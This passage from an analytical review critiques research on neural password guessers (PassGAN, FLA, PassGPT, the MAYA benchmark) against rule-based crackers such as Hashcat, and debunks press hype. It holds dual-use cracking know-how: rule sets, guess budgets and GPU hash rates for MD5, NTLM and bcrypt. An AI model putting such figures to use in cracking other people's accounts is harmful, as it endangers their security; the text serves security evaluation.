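The generator had also changed between the versions. Ten billion draws gave 529 million different strings in 2017 and 2.15 billion in 2019, which made it practical to collect more guesses. For a similar number of different guesses, however, the two generators found about the same share of passwords.

Comparing tools at equal numbers of guesses also weakens the claim, which Hitaj and colleagues make in both versions, that PassGAN generalises well to unfamiliar data. They base it on PassGAN's score dropping less than other tools' when they moved from RockYou to LinkedIn. With 441 million guesses each, PassGAN and Best64 both kept 55% of their RockYou scores on LinkedIn. Best64 found 2.2 times as many passwords as PassGAN on both sets, and the gap between them narrowed from 17 percentage points to 10 only because both scores fell.

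The comparison with FLA has a similar weakness. The team looked for passwords that PassGAN found within its seven billion guesses but that FLA would need at least ten billion to find. One was "pookypooky", which PassGAN guessed after roughly 100 million attempts and FLA would have reached after about 10<sup>29</sup>. The team concluded that FLA's probabilities for such passwords were wrong. They may well have been, but any two guessers that work differently will each find passwords that the other ranks very low. The team did not count the passwords that FLA found early and PassGAN missed. There must have been many, since FLA found 33% of the RockYou set with an eighth of the guesses PassGAN needed.

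Pasquini and colleagues narrowed the gap with an improved GAN. They found that PassGAN's training was unstable because the discriminator could easily recognise real passwords by the exact form in which the program stored their characters. Adding a little random noise to that form allowed them to train for 30 times as many rounds, and they also used deeper networks. On the same RockYou test, a billion draws then found 23.3% of the passwords, up from 15.1%, and 50 billion found 51.8%, up from 34.2%. Best64's full set of 754 million guesses, including repeats, had found 31.8%, still more than the improved GAN found with a billion draws. The improved GAN passed that score somewhere between one and ten billion draws.

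### What PassGAN added to Hashcat

To measure the gain from combining PassGAN with Best64, Hitaj and colleagues removed the passwords Best64 had found from the test sets and ran PassGAN on the rest. On RockYou, Best64 had found 630,068 passwords, and PassGAN found another 320,365, which raised the total by 51%.

Best64 alone found 31.8% of the test set, and adding PassGAN raised this to 48.0%, an increase of 16 percentage points. The 320,365 passwords that PassGAN added were 24% of the reduced test set, which contained only the passwords Best64 had missed. The 2019 text wrongly gives this share as 51%, which is the increase relative to the number Best64 found alone.

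Dividing by the baseline's own score can make a smaller gain look larger. PassGAN added 13 percentage points on LinkedIn, fewer than on RockYou, but the relative gain was 73% because Best64 had found so little there. The 2017 version had reported much lower gains, of 18 and 24%:

| Version and test set | Best64 alone | Best64 and PassGAN | Gain in percentage points | Gain relative to Best64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
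| 2017, RockYou | 31.8% | 37.7% | 5.8 | 18% |
| 2017, LinkedIn | 17.7% | 22.0% | 4.4 | 24% |
| 2019, RockYou | 31.8% | 48.0% | 16.2 | 51% |
| 2019, LinkedIn | 17.7% | 30.6% | 13.0 | 73% |

In 2017, PassGAN contributed about half a billion guesses that Best64 had not made, and in 2019 about seven billion. The baseline stayed the same, so the increase from 18% to 51% came almost entirely from giving PassGAN more guesses. A reader of only the two abstracts would probably conclude that the technology had improved that much in two years.

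Those extra guesses were much less productive than Best64's. On RockYou, Best64 found one password for every 574 guesses, while PassGAN's additional matches in 2019 took about 22,000 guesses each. Part of this difference was unavoidable, because the easiest passwords had already been found when PassGAN started. Measuring how much of it was due to PassGAN would have required giving seven billion further guesses to a conventional method, such as Hashcat with a larger rule set, and the team did not run that test.

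The paper doesn't give enough information to predict the result of that test. In 2015, better rules produced large gains on passwords created under stricter requirements and with trillions of guesses, but settings mattered less for simple passwords like RockYou's. A larger rule set would surely have found some of the 320,365 passwords, and perhaps most of them. The combined gain therefore measures what PassGAN and many more guesses added to a default configuration, and can't be used to estimate marginal uplift.

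Reversing the order makes the problem clearer. On RockYou, PassGAN found 676,439 passwords, including 356,074 that Best64 also found. It missed another 273,994 that Best64 found, despite making about 20 times as many guesses. Adding Best64 after PassGAN would have increased the number of passwords found by 41%, with only 5% more guesses. By the abstract's reasoning, that gain would be evidence that a small rule set captures a great deal that neural networks don't.

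Both gains come from the same fact, which is that the two methods find different passwords. Parish and colleagues measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Best64 and PassGAN together found 950,433 RockYou passwords, and both found 356,074 of them, or about 37%. The combined gain shows that a second guesser was useful, but another conventional guesser might have helped as much as a neural one.

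*Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking tools from academic research, repeats that PassGAN with Hashcat matches 51 to 73% more passwords than Hashcat alone. The entry leaves out two conditions of that result, Best64 and the number of guesses.

### One set of guesses, several percentages

PassGAN's own score varies almost as much as its combined gain, depending on which passwords are counted. In the 2017 version of the paper, PassGAN matched 46.9% of the RockYou test passwords, counting repeated passwords and passwords that occurred in the training data. The same guesses matched 17.3% of the distinct test passwords that were not in the training data.

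| What counts as the test set | PassGAN, 2017 | Best64, 2017 | PassGAN, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passwords, with repeats | 46.9% | 76.8% | not given |
| Distinct passwords | 26.9% | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| Distinct passwords not in the training data | 17.3% | 31.8% | 34.2% |
| Different guesses made | 0.53 billion | 0.44 billion | 7.1 billion |

Measured the same way, PassGAN's score nearly doubled, from 17.3% in the first version to 34.2% in the second. The first version's 47% was measured differently, so comparing it with the second version's 34% could make it look as if PassGAN had got worse.

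The rate for passwords outside the training data is the most informative of the three, because an attacker who has the training passwords can try them all without a neural network or rules. Best64's output contained 99.7% of the training passwords, which explains its very high scores in the first two rows. The 2017 version already included the stricter figures in its tables, but gave the 46.9% figure in its introduction and conclusion. The 2019 version improves on this by using the stricter rate for all its comparisons between tools.

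The 2019 paper also gives two different match rates for LinkedIn. Its introduction reports that PassGAN matched 8,878,284 of the 40,593,536 passwords, or 34.2%, but a later section gives the rate as 21.9%, which is what those counts work out to. The 34.2% is the RockYou rate, presumably copied here by mistake. The error makes PassGAN appear to do equally well on an unfamiliar site, when its match rate there was more than a third lower.

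### When extra guesses are cheap

Hitaj and colleagues disclosed the imbalance. Their tables give the number of guesses for every tool, and they write that rule-based tools matched or beat the others when few guesses were allowed. Their conclusion acknowledges that PassGAN needs more guesses than its competitors, which they call "negligible" beside the benefits. They mainly wanted to know whether a network could learn as much from raw passwords as experts had put into rules. For that question, the total number of matches matters more than the number of guesses needed to reach it.

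They add that an attacker could generate billions of guesses in advance, remove the duplicates and store the rest. This is practical because seven billion strings of at most ten characters take up less than 80 gigabytes, and the same list would work against any number of leaks. Storing the list saves the time spent generating guesses, but the attacker still has to hash each one.

How long that takes depends on the hash. MD5 is an old, extremely fast function that some sites still used when these leaks happened. The benchmark *GeForce RTX 5090* shows a single graphics card testing 197 billion MD5 guesses a second. At that speed, hashing PassGAN's whole list would take about 0.04 seconds, less time than getting the list to the card, so the difference between 360 million guesses and seven billion hardly matters.

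The difference is very large against bcrypt, a deliberately slow hash function. *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025), a post on Hashcat's forum, reports about 9,900 guesses a second from the same model of card at a common setting. At that speed, the card would take about ten hours to try Best64's guesses. PassGAN would need about six days to match Best64 and more than eight to finish its list. bcrypt also mixes a different random value into each user's hash, so the attacker has to repeat the work for every account. With ten hours for each account, PassGAN would find about 15% of passwords like those in the RockYou test set, and Best64 would find about 32%.

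Hashcat's developers make the same distinction in the release notes for version 5.0.0, where they write that duplicate guesses don't matter for fast hashes but waste time on slow ones. That release let Hashcat accept guesses from more elaborate generators, and the notes mention PassGAN, PCFGs and others as generators users might attach in future. Hitaj and colleagues cite the feature as a sign that combining tools is worthwhile. The notes support them on that point but include no measurement of what PassGAN would add.

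So the defence works best for fast hashes, where testing seven billion guesses takes almost no time, but that speed also removes the reason for stopping Hashcat early. At the MD5 speed above, one card could test about 12 trillion guesses in a minute, more than 200 times what the 2015 contest rules would produce from the RockYou word list. Hitaj and colleagues describe limited output as the main weakness of rules, but an attacker who exhausts one rule set can load another. PassGAN's extra matches would clearly benefit someone who had already run the large rule sets and had time left over, but the experiments did not test that case.

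The argument about expertise is stronger. Writing good rules takes skill and time, and PassGAN needed neither, so it could adapt to a new leak without an expert. For an attacker who knows nothing about passwords, this might outweigh billions of wasted guesses. But such an attacker can also download experts' rules, as the PassGAN team did. Showing that PassGAN helps beginners would require comparing it with the best rule sets they can get, on passwords unlike those the rules were made for. In the LinkedIn test, which comes closest to this, Best64 still found more than twice as many passwords as PassGAN with the same number of guesses.

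Hitaj and colleagues point out that the LinkedIn set may have favoured the rule-based tools. LinkedIn's passwords leaked as hashes, so the set contains only those that somebody had already recovered with programs such as Hashcat and John the Ripper. Passwords that only a neural network could guess would be missing, and PassGAN's true gain might be larger than 73%. This is a fair point, but it contradicts the claim in their 2017 abstract that PassGAN can generate many passwords "out of reach for current tools". The 5.3 million passwords that PassGAN added on LinkedIn were out of reach for Best64 with that word list, but people had already cracked them with conventional tools.

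## PassGAN in practitioners' hands and in the press

Hashcat beat PassGAN in the tables of the first PassGAN paper, published in September 2017, but within weeks news sites were reporting that AI had overtaken the standard cracking tools. Specialists were less impressed, and in 2020 one of them tried PassGAN on real hashes. In 2023 a security firm's study brought PassGAN back into the news as a new threat.

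### The 2017 coverage

Manning, in *Researchers Show How A.I. Is the End of Passwords*, an article for the news site Inverse, wrote that PassGAN was "significantly stronger" than either Hashcat or John the Ripper at guessing LinkedIn passwords. In fact PassGAN found 11.5% of them, John the Ripper 6.4%, and Hashcat 14.5% with gen2 and 22.9% with Best64. (These rates are higher than the ones in the previous section because they include passwords that were also in the training data.)

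The security news site Dark Reading described PassGAN's guesses as "better than the best password-cracking tools". PassGAN guessed the passwords of 47% of the test accounts, but the site reported that 47% of the passwords PassGAN generated would have worked on RockYou accounts. Only about one in 635 of PassGAN's 529 million different guesses matched any password in the test set.

Baglow's *An AI Just Cracked Your Password*, published by the Scottish technology site Digit, gave the competitors' scores, which ranged from 6 to 23%. But Baglow wrongly wrote that the researchers had given their network access to Hashcat and John the Ripper. The tools ran separately, and the team merged PassGAN's guesses with Best64's afterwards.

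The researchers encouraged some of this. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *These Powerful New Password Crackers Challenge Our Notions of 'Secure'*, Giuseppe Ateniese said the team had established that "AI has a clear edge in this type of task". His colleague Paolo Gasti said in NYIT's *Q&A with Paolo Gasti* (2017) that PassGAN had guessed about half of a few million passwords it had not seen in training. Hitaj and colleagues' published tables don't support this, because the figure of about half includes passwords that were also in the training data.

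Ateniese also compared PassGAN to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had recently beaten one of the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo had found strategies unknown to experts, and he believed that PassGAN, given enough data, would find "rules that humans cannot think about". PassGAN, however, had just lost to a small rule set that comes free with Hashcat. Ateniese acknowledged that it had only assisted Hashcat so far, but said he was certain that later versions could surpass it, which the 2019 version did only by making many more guesses.

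The combined gain was also easy to misread. The 18 to 24% came from running PassGAN after Best64, but ArkanoiD (2017), in *better machine learning for password guesses*, told a mailing list about passwords that the paper showed an "18-24% improvement over traditional techniques". That suggests that replacing Hashcat with PassGAN would find more passwords.

Other critics questioned whether the experiment represented a realistic threat. In *re Artificial intelligence just made guessing your password a whole lot easier* (2017), Geoff Kuenning, a computer scientist at Harvey Mudd College, called a news story in *Science* "seriously misleading". He pointed out that the attack needs leaked hashes, and that a thief who can steal those has probably taken more sensitive data. He added that people choose weak passwords for accounts they don't care about, as he had for LinkedIn, so the test passwords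 may be easier to guess than those that protect bank accounts. The first point doesn't account for people who use one password on several sites. Both points would apply equally to a study of Hashcat, since they don't concern the baseline.

### Weir's reply on the John the Ripper list

Matt Weir, who led the 2009 work that introduced PCFGs to password guessing, made the best early criticism of the baseline. In a message to the John the Ripper mailing list on 26 September 2017, headed *Re: 'PassGAN: A Deep Learning Approach'*, he wrote that the paper was "a bit of a mess" in its treatment of other cracking methods.

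His first objection was that the team had run John the Ripper with the SpiderLabs rules instead of its default rules or another built-in mode. The defaults may not have done better, since they had performed badly in the 2015 study, at least on complex passwords. The team's random sampling of the SpiderLabs guesses may have done more harm than its choice of rules.

Weir's second objection was more serious. The team reported that PassGAN and Best64 together found more passwords than Best64 alone, but, as Weir put it, "they didn't bother to contrast that with other attack modes + best64". Without that comparison, nobody can credit the extra passwords to the neural network. The 2019 version added more competitors but still omitted this test.

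Weir called PassGAN's results "very poor" and recommended FLA, the earlier Carnegie Mellon network, to anyone who wanted a neural guesser. He was judging from the two papers, because he knew of no public code for PassGAN. The 2019 comparison with FLA supported him. He mistakenly said that PassGAN, like FLA, predicts each character from the ones before it. Its generator produces the whole string at once, but his objections to the comparison don't depend on this detail.

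In the rest of the thread, Tim Yardley, another list member, agreed with Weir and rated even FLA as only "so-so". He said he had privately built a system that guessed passwords from information about their owners, and that it had been very successful. He gave no figures, so others can't use it as a baseline. Weir wanted researchers to spend less effort on the probabilities of letters and more on the thinking behind a password. A person can see at once that "johnusersmailinglist123" consists of words followed by digits, and Weir thought automating this kind of recognition would be useful even if it generated no guesses.

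### A penetration tester's comparison

Aaron Jones, a penetration tester at the security company Coalfire, wanted to try GANs on passwords and decided that he first needed something to compare them with. In *Baselining PassGAN* (2020), he describes attacking 207,683 hashes of real users' passwords, from sources with widely varying password policies. His test set included hashes that nobody had cracked, so it did not favour conventional tools as the LinkedIn set may have done.

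He used six word lists, ranging from RockYou, with 14 million entries, to one with 1.2 billion. He first attacked the hashes with each list directly, then with the output of four generators trained on that list. The generators were PassGAN, OMEN (a Markov model), a PCFG program, and a second PCFG program that also models grammar and meaning. He planned 30 attacks, but some failed because the generators crashed on the largest lists.

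Every attack used Hashcat with OneRuleToRuleThemAll, a strong public rule set whose successor did best in the 2025 study by Hranický and colleagues. Jones hesitated to apply rules to PassGAN's output, because a GAN is meant to make rules unnecessary. He therefore included a rule that left each guess unchanged, and he recorded which rule produced each match. This let him separate the passwords a generator had guessed outright from those that needed a rule.

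The PCFG program did best of the four generators, and when trained on the LinkedIn list it outperformed nearly everything else in the test. Jones called PassGAN "a bit of a letdown". Training took 10 to 12 hours, and he sometimes let it generate guesses for just as long. It produced them too slowly to keep one graphics card busy. A word list with rules took about 20 minutes and found far more passwords. He also trained PassGAN on the passwords he had already recovered from these same hashes, expecting this version to beat everything else, but it finished last and he didn't know why.

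Jones's test has the opposite weakness to the PassGAN paper, because the neural network may have been the method set up badly. Hitaj and colleagues had published no code with their paper, so Jones adapted other people's and said he had probably damaged it. He ran all the generators with default settings and listed "machine learning is hard" among his conclusions. PassGAN improved when he removed very long entries and non-English characters from one list, which suggests that more careful preparation would have helped further. He also didn't keep careful track of running times or give each method the same number of guesses.

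The word lists also had an advantage because they consist largely of leaked passwords, and some of the people whose hashes Jones attacked had presumably used passwords already on a list. A word list finds such a password immediately, while a generator trained on the same list has to reproduce it. A real attacker has this advantage too, so the comparison is realistic, but it is a poor measure of how well each method guesses passwords that have never leaked.

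The results are still useful evidence about one kind of user. Jones was an experienced cracker with six graphics cards, months of evenings and no special knowledge of neural networks. He would have found fewer passwords in more time if he had replaced his usual method with PassGAN. He thought it might work better as a second attack, after the easy passwords were gone and the network could learn from one organisation's habits. He did not measure how many passwords PassGAN found that every other method missed, so his test doesn't show how much would be gained by combining them.

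### The Home Security Heroes study

In April 2023, the firm Home Security Heroes announced that PassGAN had cracked 51% of a list of common passwords in under a minute. According to Android Authority, the figure rose to 65% within an hour, 71% within a day and 81% within a month. The technology site 9to5Mac described "the latest generative AI" as "scary powerful", although PassGAN was by then more than five years old. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, has a copy of another news story about the study.

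These figures measure absolute capability, and there is no result for a conventional tool on the same passwords. Tom's Hardware's *AI Can Crack Most Common Passwords In Less Than A Minute* reports that the firm trained PassGAN on 15,680,000 RockYou passwords, and other coverage says PassGAN was tested on a list of the same size. If the firm used one list for both, every test password was in the training data. An attacker with that list could find 100% of the passwords by trying every entry, which would take a graphics card a fraction of a second against a fast hash. The list probably contained duplicates, since RockYou has only 14.3 million distinct passwords. Cracking 51% of the list therefore doesn't necessarily mean cracking 51% of the distinct passwords in it.

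Dan Goodin, security editor of the technology site Ars Technica, called PassGAN "mostly hype". Tom's Guide's *PassGAN AI can crack your passwords in seconds* summarises his argument that PassGAN cracks passwords no faster than tools without AI. Goodin had consulted Jeremi Gosney, a senior principal engineer at Yahoo, who said that conventional tools could easily crack 80% of similar passwords within a few hours. By the firm's own figures, PassGAN needed more than a day to get from 71% to 81%. Gosney called the results "neither impressive nor exciting". His 80% is an expert's estimate, not a measurement on the firm's list, but it provides a comparison with conventional tools, which the headlines left out.

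Some of the rebuttals also made poor comparisons. In *AI can crack your passwords (and other very old news)*, a post on the blog of the password manager company 1Password, Barker (2023) wrote that PassGAN had cracked 34.2% of new LinkedIn passwords, while people using traditional methods had cracked roughly 90%. The correct figure for PassGAN is 21.9%, and the 34.2% repeats the error in the 2019 paper's introduction. Barker cites no source for the 90%, and the two percentages refer to different sets of passwords, because PassGAN's test set contained only passwords that people had already cracked.

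### Any seven-character password in six minutes

The firm also said that PassGAN could crack any password of seven characters in about six minutes, even one with symbols. An ordinary keyboard offers 95 characters, counting the space, so the number of possible passwords of that length is

95<sup>7</sup> ≈ 7 × 10<sup>13</sup>

Trying them all in 360 seconds requires about 190 billion guesses a second. Gasti said the team had let the machine run for several days to produce ten billion guesses with PassGAN. Even if that had taken only one day, the rate would be about 116,000 guesses a second, more than a million times too slow. PassGAN also repeats guesses and tends to generate strings that look like human passwords, so it could run for years without producing a particular random string. A program that is certain to find any password has to try every combination, which requires no machine learning.

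Ordinary hardware can try combinations at roughly the required speed. *RTX 4090 Benchmark*, which smashedsusan (2023) posted on Hashcat's forum a few months before the firm's announcement, lists speeds for a single consumer graphics card. The last column of the table divides 95<sup>7</sup> by each speed.

| Hash function | Guesses a second, one RTX 4090 | Time to try every seven-character password |
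|---|---|---|
| NTLM, used by Windows | 285.8 billion | 4 minutes |
| MD5 | 155.9 billion | 7.5 minutes |
| SHA-1 | 50.9 billion | 23 minutes |
| SHA-256 | 21.8 billion | 53 minutes |
| bcrypt, at a light setting | 239,600 | 9 years |

The claimed six minutes falls between the times for NTLM and MD5, so it reflects how fast one graphics card computes an old hash function rather than what AI can do. The claim would be wrong by a factor of nearly a million for bcrypt.

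The firm's times for other lengths fit the same explanation. Silicon's *AI Tool Cracks Common Passwords in Seconds* gives four seconds for six characters, six minutes for seven and seven hours for eight. The seventh character therefore multiplies the time by about 90, and the eighth by about 70. In an exhaustive search, each added character multiplies the time by the number of characters allowed. The factor of 70 would fit a set of letters, digits and eight symbols. Hive Systems' *Are Your Passwords in the Green?*, which explains the company's yearly tables of exhaustive-search times, limits the symbols to eight because most websites accept no others.

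If passwords draw on 70 possible characters, the six-minute claim requires only about 23 billion guesses a second, which makes PassGAN look worse. RPTU's *Passwords with 8 characters are easy to crack*, a notice from a German university, reports Hive's finding that one RTX 4090 can search all eight-character passwords in 59 minutes if the site used MD5, or in 99 years if it used bcrypt. The MD5 time is about one-seventh of the seven hours given for PassGAN.

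Home Security Heroes also put a form on its website where people could find out how long AI would take to crack their passwords. A blogger for ISACA, a professional association for information technology auditors, examined the form and found a short script running in the visitor's browser. The script calculated the time from the password's length and the types of character in it, so "password" and eight random lowercase letters would get the same answer.

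## The MAYA benchmark of 2025

By 2025 researchers had built password guessers on most of the neural network designs used to generate text and images, but nearly every paper tested its guesser differently. Corrias and colleagues, a group at Sapienza University of Rome, created MAYA to test six of these guessers under one procedure. Three of the group's four members had helped invent one of the six, PassFlow, which did poorly.

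The two best networks beat the conventional tools on average, but the size of their lead is uncertain because of how the team shortened the conventional tools' lists of guesses.

### One procedure for every guesser

Earlier papers differed in almost everything that affects a match rate. Their authors cleaned the data differently, accepted different characters, trained on different amounts of data and allowed different numbers of guesses. They also set different maximum lengths, which matters because short passwords are easier to guess. When Corrias and colleagues raised the maximum from eight characters to ten, scores fell by an average of 10.46%. Going from ten to twelve cost only another 2.15%. Most of the earlier papers had also tested their networks on little besides RockYou and LinkedIn, while MAYA covers eight leaks:

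| Leak | Service | Main language | Year | Passwords | Distinct passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Social network | English | 2012 | 60.7 million | 60.6 million |
| RockYou | Gaming | English | 2009 | 32.6 million | 14.3 million |
| 000webhost | Web hosting | English | 2015 | 15.3 million | 10.6 million |
| Taobao | Online shopping | Chinese | 2012 | 7.5 million | 6.2 million |
| Gmail | Email | Russian | 2014 | 4.9 million | 3.1 million |
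| Mail.ru | Email | Russian | 2014 | 3.7 million | 2.3 million |
| Libero | Email | Italian | 2016 | 0.67 million | 0.42 million |
| Ashley Madison | Dating | English | 2015 | 0.38 million | 0.38 million |

Corrias and colleagues used four-fifths of each leak for training and one-fifth for testing. They fixed the test set first and removed its passwords from the training data, so every guesser faced the same test, however much data it was trained on. Earlier researchers usually fixed the training data first and removed its passwords from the test set, so adding training data also changed the test.

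This procedure probably hurts rule-based tools more than networks. The most popular passwords nearly always appear in both parts of a leak, so the deletion removes them from the training data, whereas a real attacker would have kept them. A network can still learn "monkey" from "monkey12" and "monkey99", but Hashcat can only vary the words left in its list, and the missing ones are likely to be among its most productive.

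The six networks include FLA, PassGAN and the improved GAN by Pasquini and colleagues. PassGPT, a newer network, uses the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. PassGPT and FLA build passwords one character at a time, and Corrias and colleagues call such networks sequential. The team also ran conventional guessers, namely Hashcat, John the Ripper, a PCFG and the Markov program OMEN. No guesser made more than 500 million guesses.

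### What the networks found

With 500 million guesses, FLA found an average of 49.21% of the test passwords, PassGPT 37.21% and PassGAN 8.85%. FLA needed fewer than ten million guesses to outperform every other network except PassGPT. It was the oldest of the six, published in 2016. PassGPT outperformed FLA on passwords of eleven characters or more and on a few unusual kinds, such as those containing only symbols.

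These results are strong evidence that neural password guessing was not all hype. FLA and PassGPT found a large share of passwords that were absent from their training data, including many that only one person had chosen. Hitaj and colleagues had argued in 2017 that hand-written rules were "ad-hoc and based on intuitions", and that a network could learn better ones from data. They built PassGAN to prove it, but FLA had already shown more promise. PassGAN got most of the press coverage, but it was one of the weakest of the six models. It found 12.4% of the RockYou test set, not far from the 14.5% its creators reported in 2017 for a similar number of guesses on a different test set.

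All the networks did much better on simple passwords than on complex ones:

| Type of password | FLA | PassGPT | PassGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 73.8% | 62.2% | 48.5% |
| Lowercase letters only | 64.3% | 46.6% | 18.0% |
| Letters and digits | 51.1% | 34.4% | 8.2% |
| Letters, digits and symbols | 18.7% | 11.1% | 0.09% |

PassGAN's average depended heavily on its success with strings of digits. It found almost none of the passwords that mixed all three kinds of character, while FLA found nearly a fifth of them.

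The early networks struggled to match the conventional tools, and even the better ones did not always beat them. On the two smallest leaks, Ashley Madison and Libero, Hashcat beat every network except FLA. Hashcat did worse on the large leaks, so comparing FLA only with Hashcat would show a wide gap there. But on the two hardest leaks, LinkedIn and 000webhost, the PCFG came close to FLA, so FLA's marginal uplift over the PCFG was small.

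In a 2025 version of the paper's abstract, Corrias and colleagues wrote that sequential networks consistently outperformed "traditional password-guessing tools". In the abstract published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, they say only that these networks outperform other deep learning methods, and they add that two older machine learning methods "remain surprisingly highly competitive in many scenarios". They make no claim about Hashcat or John the Ripper in the new abstract.

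### Which 500 million guesses

Comparing methods at an equal number of guesses is fair only if each method's best guesses are used. FLA met this condition because the team had it list every password above a certain probability, then sorted the list and kept the 500 million that FLA rated most probable.

For Hashcat, Corrias and colleagues used the Unicorn rules, a public set sorted with the most effective rules first, and kept the first 500 million guesses. But Hashcat applied all the rules to one word before moving on to the next. Suppose there were 1,000 rules (an invented figure). A list of 300,000 words, about the size of the Ashley Madison training data, would yield 300 million guesses, so Hashcat would get through the whole list. A list of ten million words would yield ten billion guesses, and the first 500 million would come from just 500,000 words, leaving the other 95% of the list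 unused.

John the Ripper applied each rule to the whole word list before starting the next, so its early guesses covered every word. But its rules, a set that ships with the program, were in no particular order, so the team drew a random sample from all the guesses these rules produced. The PassGAN team had done the same with two of its rule sets. With a larger word list, John the Ripper produced more guesses, and a smaller share of its successful ones ended up in the sample.

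Corrias and colleagues suggest both effects as the reason the rule-based tools fell behind on large leaks. The explanation is reasonable and candid, but it means that part of the decline comes from how they cut the lists. It also seems inconsistent with an appendix in one version of the paper, where the team writes that sorting the rules let them choose how many to use based on the size of each dataset. If they had done that, Hashcat would have worked through most of each list and its guesses would not have been concentrated on a few words.

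Some of the decline would probably remain even with a better cut. LinkedIn supplied about 40 million training passwords of up to twelve characters, so 500 million guesses allow only about a dozen variations of each, compared with nearly 1,700 for Ashley Madison. A network can learn from a larger dataset without needing more guesses to use it, which is an advantage when guesses are limited.

Results from the 2019 PassGAN paper suggest that this advantage need not be large. When Hitaj and colleagues ran all of Best64 on their whole RockYou word list, it made about half as many guesses as FLA and found nearly as many passwords. That study used a different test set and set up FLA differently, so its results can't be compared directly with MAYA's.

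### Have conventional tools reached a ceiling?

In 2025, Corrias and colleagues concluded that language models will probably keep getting better at guessing passwords, while traditional tools have "likely reached their performance ceiling". The forecast about language models may well be right, but the claim about traditional tools doesn't follow from the experiment.

To find a tool's ceiling, a researcher would have to keep improving its settings until the improvements stopped helping. The MAYA team ran Hashcat with one public rule set and John the Ripper in a default configuration. In 2015, Ur and colleagues had raised Hashcat's score on complex passwords from 2% to 30% by changing the rules and letting them run. A longer word list can't reduce what a tool is able to find, only what it finds in the first 500 million guesses or in a random sample. The falling scores on large leaks therefore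 reflect the limit on guesses and are little evidence about the tools themselves.

The statistical tools could also have been stronger. The team ran OMEN as a 4-gram model, which looks at the previous three characters, though the best Markov models typically use five. OMEN and the PCFG both came from a public program that can mix their guesses, and the team turned mixing off. That makes sense for measuring each method alone, but an attacker would have no reason to do it, since the 2015 study and the later one by Parish and colleagues both found that combining different guessers works well.

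Some of the compromises may instead have hurt the networks. The team trained the improved GAN for 400,000 rounds rather than the original four million, because the full run would have taken too long and further training brought little benefit. It also stopped training PassFlow early when progress slowed. These two models might have scored somewhat higher with more time, but they were far behind FLA and PassGPT.

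### Overlap and combined gain

Corrias and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how much the networks' guesses overlapped, including guesses that matched no password. Only the pair FLA and PassGPT had an index above 0.1. At an index of 0.1, two lists of 500 million different guesses each would share about 91 million.

A low index doesn't show that two networks are worth combining, since most of the guesses that differ are useless. Even FLA, which found 60% of the RockYou test set, matched a test password with fewer than one guess in a hundred. The team therefore introduced a second measure, the mergeability index, which counts only passwords that were in the test set:

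mergeability = (found by either − found by the better one) ÷ found by the better one

The team averages this index over the datasets. For example, in the PassGAN paper's RockYou test, Best64 found 630,068 passwords, PassGAN found 676,439 and the two together found 950,433, which would give an index of (950,433 − 676,439) ÷ 676,439, or 0.41. The PassGAN abstract reported a gain of 51% for the same pair because it divided by Best64's smaller score. The index always divides by the better score, so the result doesn't depend on which tool is chosen as the baseline.

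Combinations of the four weaker networks found 18 to 30% more passwords than the better network in each combination. FLA had the lowest mergeability of the six, and the team concludes that it generally finds the passwords the others find, as well as additional ones.

This is probably true, but the result also follows partly from the models' scores. A weak guesser can add no more than its own score to a strong one's total, even if the two crack none of the same passwords. On the average scores, PassGAN could raise FLA's total by at most 8.85 ÷ 49.21, or 18%. So the index can't approach 1 for that pair, although Corrias and colleagues describe a value near 1 as the sign that two models find different passwords. PassGPT is a better test because it could have added up to 76%.

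PassGPT was the most useful model to combine with FLA. On average, adding it helped more than adding the other four networks together. The gains were substantial on the LinkedIn and RockYou leaks, but on 000webhost and Mail.ru, all six networks together found only about one percentage point more than FLA alone. In the published version, Corrias and colleagues put the average gain from combining models at about 7 points.

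The six networks together can make up to three billion guesses, so some of the 7 points would have come from letting FLA continue past 500 million. All the networks were still finding passwords at that point. Even PassGAN, which benefited least from extra guesses, found about a fifth more passwords when its allowance doubled from 250 million to 500 million. An attacker who already uses Hashcat would mainly want to know how many passwords FLA finds that Hashcat misses, and the gain from combining neural networks doesn't measure that.

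### Training on other people's passwords

The scores so far come from networks trained and tested on the same leak. An attacker with a newly stolen database usually has to train on passwords leaked from another service. To measure how much this lowers the scores, Corrias and colleagues trained the networks on one leak and tested them on another. The table gives some of the results for the RockYou test set.

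| Trained on | FLA | PassGPT | PassFlow | PassGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockYou | 60.5% | 48.9% | 18.5% | 12.4% |
| LinkedIn | 45.1% | 36.2% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| 000webhost | 26.7% | 13.8% | 11.4% | 4.1% |
| Mail.ru | 27.0% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 7.4% |
| Taobao | 23.8% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 6.4% |

FLA kept three-quarters of its score when trained on LinkedIn passwords, and less than half when trained on any of the other three sets. PassGPT lost even more. Corrias and colleagues reasonably describe the networks as generalising well, since they still guess many passwords from people who speak another language. But the best network's score fell by more than 30 percentage points, more than the gap between FLA and PassGPT.

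FLA did no better on RockYou after training on 000webhost, which is also an English-language leak, than after training on the Russian Mail.ru. The likely reason is 000webhost's password policy. About 93% of 000webhost passwords combine letters and digits. Almost none consist only of lowercase letters, the most common kind of password in RockYou (42%), so FLA would rarely have seen that kind in training.

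Weak networks sometimes appear to generalize better to passwords from a new site. PassGAN guessed 4.7% of the LinkedIn test set after training on RockYou, but only 4.0% after training on LinkedIn. Corrias and colleagues think such networks learn only the broad features of passwords, which carry over from site to site, and miss the details that make FLA and PassGPT accurate. That would explain why PassGAN lost no accuracy when trained on another site's passwords. FLA did lose accuracy when trained on RockYou instead of LinkedIn, but it still guessed 31.5% of the LinkedIn test set.

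More strangely, PassFlow found more RockYou passwords after training on Taobao than after training on RockYou, and beat PassGPT. The team suggests that PassFlow may be more flexible than stronger models when the training and test passwords come from different populations. Feedback could also explain much of this robustness, because PassFlow and the improved GAN both adjust their guesses using the test passwords they have already found. In the 2021 study by Pasquini and colleagues, similar feedback greatly improved an ordinary rule attack without any neural network. Giving the same feedback to FLA and Hashcat would test this explanation.

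### Time, larger budgets and expert rules

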